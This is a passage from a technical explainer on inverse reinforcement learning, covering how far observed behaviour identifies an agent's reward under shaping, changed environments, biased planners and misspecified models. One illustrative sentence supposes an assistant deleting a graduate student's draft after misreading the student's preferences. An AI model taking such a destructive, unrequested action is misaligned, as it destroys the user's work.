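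For example, a learner in the two rooms might be more patient than the agent, with a discount factor of 0.9. With the original rewards, it would move to B and stay there, for a return of 8.5 if it started in A or 10 if it started in B. With the shaped rewards, it faces an extra penalty of 1.6 for each step that ends in B, so it would stay in A, or leave B if it started there. Its true return would then be 0 from either room.

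These theorems are about the worst rewards that fit the data. A method might still choose a reward that transfers well, perhaps because it favours simple rewards and the true one is simple. But the observed behaviour doesn't support that reward over others that fit equally well.

### How much ambiguity a use can tolerate

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues proposed a way to check, which Skalse and Abate developed further. The method groups together all the rewards that would produce exactly the same data, since no amount of that data can separate them. It then checks whether the rewards within each group would give the same answer in the intended use, such as the same best policy. If they would, it does not matter which of them a method returns. The original and shaped rewards give the same answer for a learner in rooms with a working door,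 but different answers for a learner behind a jammed one.

The data and the behavioural model determine whether two rewards can be distinguished, whichever algorithm is used. The same reasoning applies to intermediate quantities computed from the reward. For example, a Boltzmann-rational policy depends on the reward only through the optimal action values, so if two rewards have the same optimal action values, no analysis of the policy can distinguish them.

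The three standard behavioural models compare as follows when the model is correct and the data are unlimited.

| Observed agent | Best policy in the same environment | Ranking of all policies in the same environment | Best policy after the transitions or discount factor change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Yes, if the agent sometimes takes every optimal action | Usually not | Not guaranteed |
| Boltzmann-rational | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
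| Soft-optimal | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |

Optimal behaviour is compatible with the widest range of rewards. Every reward that explains it has the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − g(s,a), where v(s) is the value of state s and g(s,a) is the value the agent would lose by taking action a there. This loss is zero for the actions the agent takes and can be any positive number for the others. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choices determine the loss, because it equals 1/β times the logarithm of how many times more often the agent takes its most frequent action than action a.

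The losses matter when someone has to choose between two imperfect policies. Under the original rewards, an agent that starts in A gets 0 by staying there forever and −0.67 by moving back and forth between the rooms. If the rewards were instead −10 for staying in A, 1 for staying in B and 0 for switching in either direction, an optimal agent would behave exactly as before, but staying in A would be worth −20 and moving back and forth 0. Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals can occur without changing optimal behaviour in every environment except one with a single state and two actions.

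The condition in the table's first row concerns ties. An agent that is indifferent between two actions may always take the same one out of habit. If the observer allows for this, an action the agent never takes may be as good as the one it does take. A reward that is the same everywhere then fits any behaviour again, and a learner that optimised it could take any action.

### People who change their minds

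The results so far assume that the agent discounts exponentially, by the same factor for each step of delay. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a reward t steps away given a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that the ambiguity is then worse, because it can leave the best policy undetermined even when the environment stays the same.

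Their example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals.

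An observer therefore has to decide how the person deals with the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to each type. For the naïve and sophisticated types, they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a version of potential shaping, which again shifts all the action values in a given state by the same amount. The shaped reward has no simple formula, but one can compute it by working backwards from the end of the episode.

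Even an observer who correctly assumes that the person is naïve can't tell the original rewards from rewards of 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits. Both sets of rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, noise included, because under both the person values buying 1 more than going home at the start, and going home 1 more than exercising afterwards. But the original rewards describe someone who wants to be fit and keeps putting off exercise, while the alternative rewards describe someone who likes having a membership and gains nothing from using it.

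Suppose an adviser wants to know what would be best for this person under consistent discounting at 0.9 per step. Under the original rewards, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to a person who has joined, so the adviser should encourage it. Under the alternative rewards, it is worth −1, so the adviser should leave the person alone.

Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs of rewards exist in almost every environment where episodes have a limited length, for all three types of person. The exception is when the person's discount for the first step of delay equals the adviser's. Even then, some environments leave the best policy undetermined unless their discounting agrees over every delay that can occur.

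## Observations that narrow the reward down

A shaped reward explains an agent's behaviour only under particular transition probabilities and a particular discount factor. An observer can therefore rule it out by watching the same agent when these change.

Suppose the agent in the two rooms is soft-optimal with α = 1, noisier than before. While the door works, it switches out of A 50% of the time under both the original and the shaped rewards. If the door jams, both actions leave the agent in A, so only the immediate rewards affect its choice. Under the original rewards, 0 for staying and −0.5 for trying to switch, it tries the door with probability e^−0.5/(1 + e^−0.5), or 38%. Under the shaped rewards, 0 and 1.5, the probability is 82%. If the agent then tried the door on four of ten turns, that behaviour would be about 70 times as likely under the original rewards as under the shaped ones.

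The jammed door also rules out every other shaped reward. The log odds of switching when the door is jammed, log(38/62) = −0.5, equal the difference in reward between the two actions in A. When the door works, the log odds are almost zero, and they equal that same difference plus half the difference in value between the rooms. Being in B must therefore be worth about 1 more than being in A. A single environment leaves one free number for each room. The difference in value fixes the difference between these two numbers, so only a constant added to all four rewards remains undetermined.

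### When two environments are different enough

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this result for soft-optimal agents that share a reward but differ in their transition probabilities or discount factors. The condition concerns pairs of functions w and w̃ that assign a number to each state and satisfy

w(s) − γ₁E₁[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ₂E₂[w̃(s′)] for every state and action,

where the subscripts refer to the two environments. If this equation holds only when at least one of the functions is constant, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. In other words, every change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in the first environment, apart from adding a constant, must alter behaviour in the second.

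Two environments can look very different and still fail this test. In a building with a third room, C, jamming the door between A and B would expose any potential that differs between those two rooms, but not one that is zero in A and B and 5 in C. The theorem also assumes a known behavioural model, and the next section explains why more environments do not help without one.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to check the condition using a matrix with one row for each action in each state and one column for each state in each environment. Each entry is 1 if the row's state matches the column's state and 0 otherwise, minus the discounted probability that the row's action leads to the column's state in that environment. The matrix below is for a door that works in one environment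 and is jammed from both sides in the other.

| Room and action | Working door: A | Working door: B | Jammed door: A | Jammed door: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, switch | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, switch | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows. Here it is 3, because the last row equals the first plus the second minus the third. With n states, two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, which is 3 for two rooms. For three agents, the required rank is 3n − 1.

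Two agents in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. An agent with a discount factor of 0 would switch out of A 38% of the time even with a working door, because it ignores what happens next. Rolland and colleagues show that the behaviour of two agents with different, known discount factors determines the reward if only constant functions of the state have the same average value at the next step under every action. The two rooms meet this condition because staying and switching lead to different places.

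These conditions assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. If the second door failed on one attempt in a hundred instead of always, the matrix would still have rank 3. But the original and shaped rewards would predict switching rates that differ by less than half a percentage point, and an observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell the two rewards apart. Even tiny errors in the transition probabilities can also raise the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test, which the matrix must pass by a margin that grows with the possible error.

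Some rewards remain hidden however many agents the observer watches. If an agent enjoys sunshine but cannot affect the weather, the enjoyment adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the agent's behaviour does not reveal it. The same is true of an agent's enjoyment of any variable that changes independently of its actions and of everything else in the environment.

A learner may not need to know this part of the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that if watching an agent in a third environment would reveal nothing new about the reward, then every reward that fits the first two environments gives the best policy in the third. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra cell. Observing four agents, each under a different pattern of winds, was enough to find the best policy for any other pattern, although it did not fully determine the reward.

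### A deadline instead of a second environment

A single environment can be enough if the agent has a deadline. On its last turn, a soft-optimal agent with α = 1 in room A switches 38% of the time, as it would behind a jammed door, because switching can't affect any later reward. On the turn before, it switches 48% of the time, because reaching B would give it one rewarding turn there. The difference between the two rates shows how much that turn in B is worth.

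Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found when an agent's behaviour under a deadline identifies its reward, for environments where the same action in the same state always has the same outcome. They draw a graph with a point for each pair of a state and an action, and an arrow from each pair to every pair that can come next. When every point can be reached from every other, behaviour under a distant enough deadline determines the reward up to a constant if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop.

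An action that leaves the agent where it is creates a loop of length 1, which is enough. If the agent had to change rooms on every turn, all loops would have even length. With a discount factor of 0.5, adding 1 to every reward in A and subtracting 2 from every reward in B would then cancel out over each round trip. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's rewards to design a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

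Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with chance outcomes, under further conditions on how much the agent's actions can vary the outcome. The observer must also know what the final state is worth to the agent. Suppose the observer assumes the final state is worth nothing, but the agent expects being in B after the record ends to be worth 4. On its last turn in A, the agent would switch 82% of the time, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it liked going through the door.

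### Letting the observer choose the environment

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity about a reward into two kinds. Representational ambiguity covers the scale and zero point, which make no difference to behaviour in any environment, and the constant reward, which fits all behaviour. Experimental ambiguity is everything else, and it remains only until the observer tries the environment that would resolve it. They prove that if the agent is perfectly optimal and its reward depends only on the state, an observer who can set the transition probabilities freely can reduce the experimental ambiguity as far as desired.

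The method first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is forever or move to the other state in the pair. One environment can hold all the pairs, so a single environment halves the number of candidates. The observer then makes the best and worst states impossible to leave, and offers the agent a choice in each remaining state between staying there and accepting a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and to the best with probability 1 − p. If the agent is indifferent when p is 0.7, the state's reward is 0.3 on a scale where the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. The observer finds this point by repeatedly halving the range of possible values of p, again for all states at once. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about 27 environments.

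An experimenter might only be able to choose from a limited set of environments, such as those made by moving the walls of a maze. For this case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. For each candidate environment, the observer works out which behaviour by the agent would rule out the fewest rewards, then picks the environment where even that behaviour would rule out the most. They prove that this rule eliminates nearly as many rewards as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more environments.

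In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, sometimes passing through a square y. The observer cannot tell from this whether y is also rewarding. Watching the agent in a second maze shows that it is. A third maze helps show how the two rewards compare, because the agent goes to y rather than x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

### Choosing the most informative environment

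*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for noisy agents and a fixed list of environments. The method assumes that the agent is soft-optimal with a known α and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

Some changes to the weights do not alter the agent's behaviour in a given environment, such as potential shaping or changes to the rewards in places the agent cannot reach. The environment's identifiable subspace consists of the directions that remain after removing these changes. With no deadline, the working-door and jammed-door environments each have two identifiable directions out of four, and together they have three.

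Within this subspace, the agent's behaviour responds more strongly to some changes than to others, and a stronger response means that each demonstration carries more information. The method scores an environment by its information gain:

gain = largest value, over all directions, of (information the environment offers) / (information already collected)

Suppose the observer has collected 10 units of information in one direction and 1 in another. An environment that offers 2 units in the first direction has a gain of 0.2, and one that offers 1 unit in the second has a gain of 1. The method picks the second environment, even though it offers less information.

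How much the observer can learn from each environment depends on the reward, which the observer does not yet know. The method therefore begins with a warm-up, trying each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment with the largest estimated information gain, observes the agent there and updates the estimate.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the value a learner loses in the worst of the available environments shrinks in proportion to 1/N, ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of demonstrations. The bound on this loss grows with the number of identifiable directions. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. In an environment outside the list, the learner may lose more value because of directions that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations do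 not reduce this additional loss.

They tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then acted in 1,000 new ones. In the first set, all pairs of environments differed to a similar degree, while in the second, some pairs differed much more than others. The table gives the value lost in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100.

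| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier active method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a plain copy of the agent's behaviour. Variety made the biggest difference in the first set of environments, where taking them in turn did almost as well as actively choosing among them. Active choice helped more in the second set, where some environments were nearly redundant.

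The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a test with 100 random mazes, where active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with a warm-up, which the proof covers, caught up only after about 60. The proof does not imply a reduction here even for that version, because its guarantee for active choice is better only when there are more environments than identifiable directions, and the 100 mazes had 245 unknown rewards. The method often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The agent moved at random in these mazes, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding.

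### Assumptions in place of data

An observer who sees the agent in only one environment can replace the missing data with an assumption. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. This supplies the one fact per state that the classification method described earlier needs.

If the assumption is false, the inferred reward can have the wrong sign. Suppose the observer of the two rooms assumes that staying has a reward of 0 in both rooms, when it is 1 in B. The observer will infer rewards of 0.5 for leaving A and −2 for leaving B, when the true rewards are −0.5 and 0. The inferred rewards explain the behaviour perfectly while the door works, but a learner that used them would push at a jammed door forever. Behaviour in a single environment cannot reveal the error, because whatever value the observer gives to the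 fixed action, the observer can choose the other rewards to fit any soft-optimal policy.

Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, as in the proof for AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier. An observer can sometimes check this. If it held in the two rooms, the agent's choice would affect only where it went next, so it would choose the action that leads to B equally often from either room. But with α = 1 it chooses that action 50% of the time from A and 82% of the time from B, so no reward that depends only on the room fits exactly. An observer who fitted one anyway would miss the penalty for pushing at the door. If the door then opened on only one attempt in four, a learner with that reward would keep pushing when it should stay.

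Even when the reward depends only on the state, behaviour in one environment may not determine it. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state. When the outcome of every action is certain, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when a chain of such links connects all the states. For example, suppose a commuter travels each morning from home to one of two offices and returns each evening. The two offices are linked, but home is not linked to either. An observer can therefore learn from the commuter's choices which office the commuter prefers, but not whether the commuter would rather be at work or at home. Cao and colleagues note that the original paper on AIRL gave a similar condition but did not state precisely what the agent's actions must be able to do.

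## Separating goals from mistakes

Watching an agent in more environments narrows down its reward only if the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. With people, the observer has to infer this too. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably misjudged how long the work would take. But an observer who assumed that the student overvalues the near future might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

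### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is the person's whole method, biases included, of turning a reward into a policy, p(R). The observer sees only the person's policy, π, and a planner and reward are compatible with it if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the entire policy, so further watching would add nothing.

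Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner turns R into π. The proof uses a planner p that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π, so R is compatible with the behaviour. The agent that moves to room B and stays there might therefore want only to be in room A, and be very bad at getting what it wants.

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the planner can return the observed behaviour in each of them too. The same problem arises with a less contrived planner. Suppose one agent maximises a reward R and another minimises −R. The two agents behave identically in every environment. For example, if the door between the rooms jams, the first agent stays in A under the original rewards because each push has a reward of −0.5. The second also stays in A, because each push has a reward of +0.5 and it is minimising reward.

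### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner–reward pairs for any given deterministic policy, each of which fits it. For the agent that moves to B and stays there, the pairs are as follows.

| Planner | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch | Best policy for this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Move to B and stay |
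| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Move to A and stay |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |

In the first explanation, the agent enjoys whatever it does and never makes a mistake. In the second, everything it does is a mistake. In the third, it has no goals. A learner that adopted the first reward would copy the agent and push at a jammed door forever. One that adopted the second would do the opposite of the agent in both rooms.

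Reversing the true explanation produces an even worse result. A learner that maximised the negative of the original rewards would move back and forth between the rooms forever. Starting from room A, its true return would be −0.67, the lowest of any policy.

A cautious learner might look for a policy that does reasonably well under every reward. A policy's regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the same reward, V*_R − V^π_R. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that when an agent receives a corrupted reward signal, every policy has at least half of the greatest possible regret under some reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to inferring rewards from behaviour, since a person's biases corrupt the evidence in a similar way.

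The proof uses a reward and its negative. For any policy π, the regret under R plus the regret under −R is

(V*_R − V^π_R) + (V*_−R + V^π_R) = V*_R + V*_−R

The best return under −R is the negative of the worst return under R, so this sum is the gap between the best and worst returns under R. If R is the reward with the widest gap, that gap is the greatest possible regret, and π's regret must be at least half of that under either R or −R. In the two rooms, with rewards between −1 and 1, returns range from −2 to 2, so the greatest possible regret is 4 and any policy the learner chooses could have a regret of at least 2.

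### Does simplicity help?

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and show that preferring the simplest theory doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs.

Given the shortest program that encodes a compatible planner and reward, one more instruction produces the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for instance, needs only a reward of 1 for actions that match the policy and 0 for all others, plus a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. Reversing a planner and its reward takes two minus signs, so the reversed pair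 is also about as long as the original.

How much length these conversions add depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that represents the true planner and reward with the single character 0 and needs a million characters for every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the conversions never add more than some small number of bits, c. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary languages can express all the conversions briefly.

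| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits any policy | Theorem |
| The three degenerate pairs fit the policy | Theorem |
| Every policy risks half of the greatest possible regret | Theorem |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair | Theorem, if the language is reasonable |
| The reversed pair is within c bits of the original | Theorem, if the language is reasonable |
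| The pair that people would accept as right is clearly longer than the shortest | Conjecture |

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour is to run their real planner on their real reward, the greedy pair would have to contain that whole program plus a few extra lines, and the true pair would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human biases are intricate, but this doesn't prove the conjecture, because the behaviour those biases produce is just as intricate.

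Their better argument is that the right pair of planner and reward must contain information that the policy lacks. In one well-known experiment, people offered more for goods if the last digits of their social security number were high, an effect called anchoring. The policy includes only what they offered, but the right pair must also specify how much of each offer was a mistake. People's judgements about this vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions. This makes the conjecture plausible, but it remains unproved.

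Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair is almost as short as the true one. A prior that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit might favour the true pair by a modest factor, but that factor would depend on how the language handles minus signs, not on the person's behaviour. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the problem either, because the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy.

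### Why better prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano had made a related point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes all difficulties with data and computation, but he considers it unsolved.

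The table already predicts the person perfectly, so it can't be improved in the way machine learning usually improves a model, by making its predictions more accurate. A machine that followed the table would only imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs information about which choices to discard as errors, which has to come from the behavioural model. This is why Christiano says the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

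He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company, where it is unclear what a perfect human would do. A principled answer to what the human brain optimises might be reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values.

### Beliefs that look like preferences

A person who behaves sensibly can also mislead an observer by being wrong about the facts. Someone who walks to a closed café may want coffee and not know it is closed, or may know and enjoy the walk.

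Suppose the walk to the café lowers a person's utility by 1, the coffee raises it by v, and the person thinks the café is open with probability q. The expected utility of going is then qv − 1. This is 0.8 for someone who is 90% sure that the café is open and values coffee at 2, and also for someone who thinks the chance is only 30% but values coffee at 6. A third person, who knows that the café is closed but gets 0.8 from the walk itself, would go just as often. If another café is open but walking there lowers utility by 3, a helper should send only the second person there, and the third doesn't need help.

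In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built a program that infers an agent's beliefs, preferences and biases together. It assigns prior probabilities to many combinations of these, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain the agent's path across a map. In one case, a walker takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. If the walker probably thought the noodle shop was open, the route is evidence of a taste for noodles. If not, the route isn't evidence about noodles, and the walker may have taken it to avoid being tempted by a doughnut shop on the shorter route.

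When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same path, the three most common kinds of explanation were the three that the program rated highest. One person wrote that the walker "was heading towards the noodle shop first" and found it closed. The agreement shows that the program produces explanations people find natural, but not that people or the program can reliably identify the true one.

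Knowing what an agent could see helps separate its goals from its mistakes. In a test from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), an agent walks past a Chinese and a Mexican restaurant, reaches a room from which it can see a Japanese one, and returns to the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the path suggests that the agent likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it is open, the same path suggests no strong preference. This reasoning still assumes that the agent acts sensibly on what it sees.

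Beliefs can remain hidden even when the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise a known outcome. It has learned their effects exactly, and the outcome occurs in 60% of patients on the first treatment and 40% on the second. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Under one causal model that fits all the earlier data, the outcome would occur in 80% of these patients on the first treatment and 20% on the second. Under another model that fits the same data, the rates would be 40% and 80%. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict its choice, even though the AI is assumed to be optimal.

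Looking inside the agent may not separate its goals from its mistakes either. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong poker hand against Bob. She may call because she wants his money and expects to win. Or she may call because she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the one hand that beats hers. These two possible rewards are exact opposites. An observer could tell from her algorithm which one she has, but only if they already knew which variable represented her estimate of Bob's hand. In a later essay, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues more generally that an observer can label the parts of one program as "beliefs" and "preferences" in several ways. He suggests narrowing the options by assuming, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

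### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. For example, Armstrong notes in *Normative assumptions* that almost everyone considers anchoring a bias rather than a human value. The impossibility results apply to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

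One candidate assumption is that expressions of regret are sincere and correct. If the agent leaves room B and says, "I shouldn't have done that," the statement is then evidence that leaving was a mistake. Without the assumption, the statement is just another action, and an agent that did the opposite of what it wanted would also say the opposite of what it meant. Even with the assumption, an observer could still suppose that the agent acts against its goals but reports them accurately, or the reverse. But Armstrong argues that such mixed planners are more complex, so a preference for simplicity can begin to count against them, especially after many similar episodes.

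People also express regret out of politeness or to win approval, so the assumption is false as it stands. A better version would have to specify when regret is sincere, and any evidence for that would rest on further assumptions. In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong argues that a simple assumption can single out a very complicated reward. But when people disagree about what is irrational, someone has to decide whose judgement to build into the assumptions.

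### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying its biases. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on 14 × 14 grids. Some planned perfectly, some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half also chose their actions noisily. A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and a reward as input and returning a policy.

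One method trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. A second method used no known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The table gives averages over all the demonstrators. The first results column shows how much true reward was earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum. The second shows the share of the demonstrator's actions predicted correctly on new maps.

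| Method | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67% | 59% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 80% | 59% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 60% |
| Start near optimal, then learn both together | 86% | 61% |
| Learn both together from a random start | 3% | 69% |

Nothing in the last method favoured a planner that pursues its reward over one that avoids it. The method predicted actions best, but the rewards it inferred were nearly useless, roughly as one would expect from the impossibility results. Starting with a near-optimal planner avoided this failure because it made the method unlikely, from the outset, to explain the behaviour as avoiding reward.

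Learning the planner helped, but the neural network introduced its own errors. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planning algorithm earned 98% of the maximum reward, while the network trained on known rewards earned 87%. The exact algorithm was much less robust, earning only 9% when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. Shah and colleagues conclude that a practical method would need to combine learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

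Both successful methods also rely on assumptions that real people may not satisfy. They require each demonstrator to plan the same way across tasks, but someone who plans carefully when driving may not do so when investing. Somebody must also supply the known rewards. An experimenter can offer participants money for reaching a square on a grid, but has to assume that they want the money and aren't also trying to finish quickly or please the experimenter.

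### Mistakes as the best use of limited resources

Another approach derives biases from the limits of the mind. A resource-rational planner makes the best use of limited time, memory and attention, so it may skip a calculation when the likely benefit is too small to justify the effort. This gives the observer a principled reason to expect some mistakes and not others. For instance, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as searching only a little way ahead and replanning as they go. The system it describes can infer a goal even from a plan that fails.

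Assuming that the agent is resource-rational makes it implausible that the agent plans carefully to minimise its reward, since it would do all the work of planning and get the worst result. But the assumption doesn't rule out the greedy explanation of the two-room agent, in which the agent is rewarded for whatever it does. Such an agent gets the highest possible return without looking ahead, so it is as resource-rational as an agent can be. The observer still has to assume something about which rewards are plausible.

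An observer also doesn't know how burdensome the agent finds thinking, and this can trade off against the reward. Someone who ignores the small print in a contract may not care about it or may find it tiring to read. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives inequalities that test whether an agent's choices in several environments are consistent with maximising utility minus a cost of attention. Like Afriat's inequalities for shoppers, these can refute the model, but choices that pass the test are compatible with a set of possible utilities and attention costs, not a single answer.

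Armstrong and Mindermann add that many biases may have been good uses of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. Using this idea to infer rewards would require knowing those environments. It would also assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they reject.

Some mistakes disappear with practice, which gives the observer another kind of evidence. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches an agent that is still learning to act well. They assume either that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero or that its behaviour approaches a Boltzmann-rational policy. Under these assumptions, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Such an assumption lets an observer treat a beginner's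 early choices as weaker evidence than later ones, but it doesn't help with mistakes that the person never stops making.

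## What a wrong model of the agent does to the inferred reward

Behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes, so every practical method assumes a model of how the agent behaves, and no simple model describes people exactly. If small errors in the model always caused only small errors in the inferred reward, better psychology would steadily improve the results, but if a tiny error could ruin the reward, even a very good model of people might not be good enough.

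### Errors that do no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies which errors each behavioural model can tolerate. Let f be the rule the observer assumes and g the rule the agent follows, each turning a reward into a policy. If the true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and infers a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to g if, for every R, every such R′ is equivalent to R. The definition also requires that assuming f lead to an equivalent reward when the agent does follow f, and that f be able to produce every policy that g can.

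Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires two rewards to have the same best policies in a given environment, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policy | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | A wrong β |
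| Soft-optimal | A wrong α and some other errors | A wrong α |

In the two rooms, an observer who assumes β is 8 when it is 4 infers that every mistake loses half as much value as it really does. Halving every loss leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the observer must let all the rewards shrink together. If the observer fixes the other rewards in advance and estimates only the penalty for leaving A, the wrong β distorts that estimate.

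Now suppose the agent takes the best action 90% of the time in both rooms, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 4 infers that a mistake loses 0.55 in either room, but the true losses are 0.25 in A and 1.75 in B. The best policy under the inferred reward is still to move to B and stay there. But for an agent that starts in A, the inferred reward ranks moving back and forth forever above staying in A, the reverse of their true order.

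Assuming that the agent is optimal leaves no room for deviations from optimal behaviour, because the observer treats whatever the agent does as correct. Whenever the agent's real decision rule produces a policy that isn't optimal, the observer infers a reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward.

### Errors in the discount factor and the environment

A model with the wrong discount factor does not meet even the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate prove this for every model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, unless the agent's actions do not affect its next state.

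In the two-room example, the original and shaped rewards produce the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.5 but opposite best policies at 0.9. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.9 infers the same reward whichever of the two the agent has, so the inferred reward must be wrong in one of the cases.

The same argument applies to errors in the transition probabilities, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

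### Measuring the distance between two rewards

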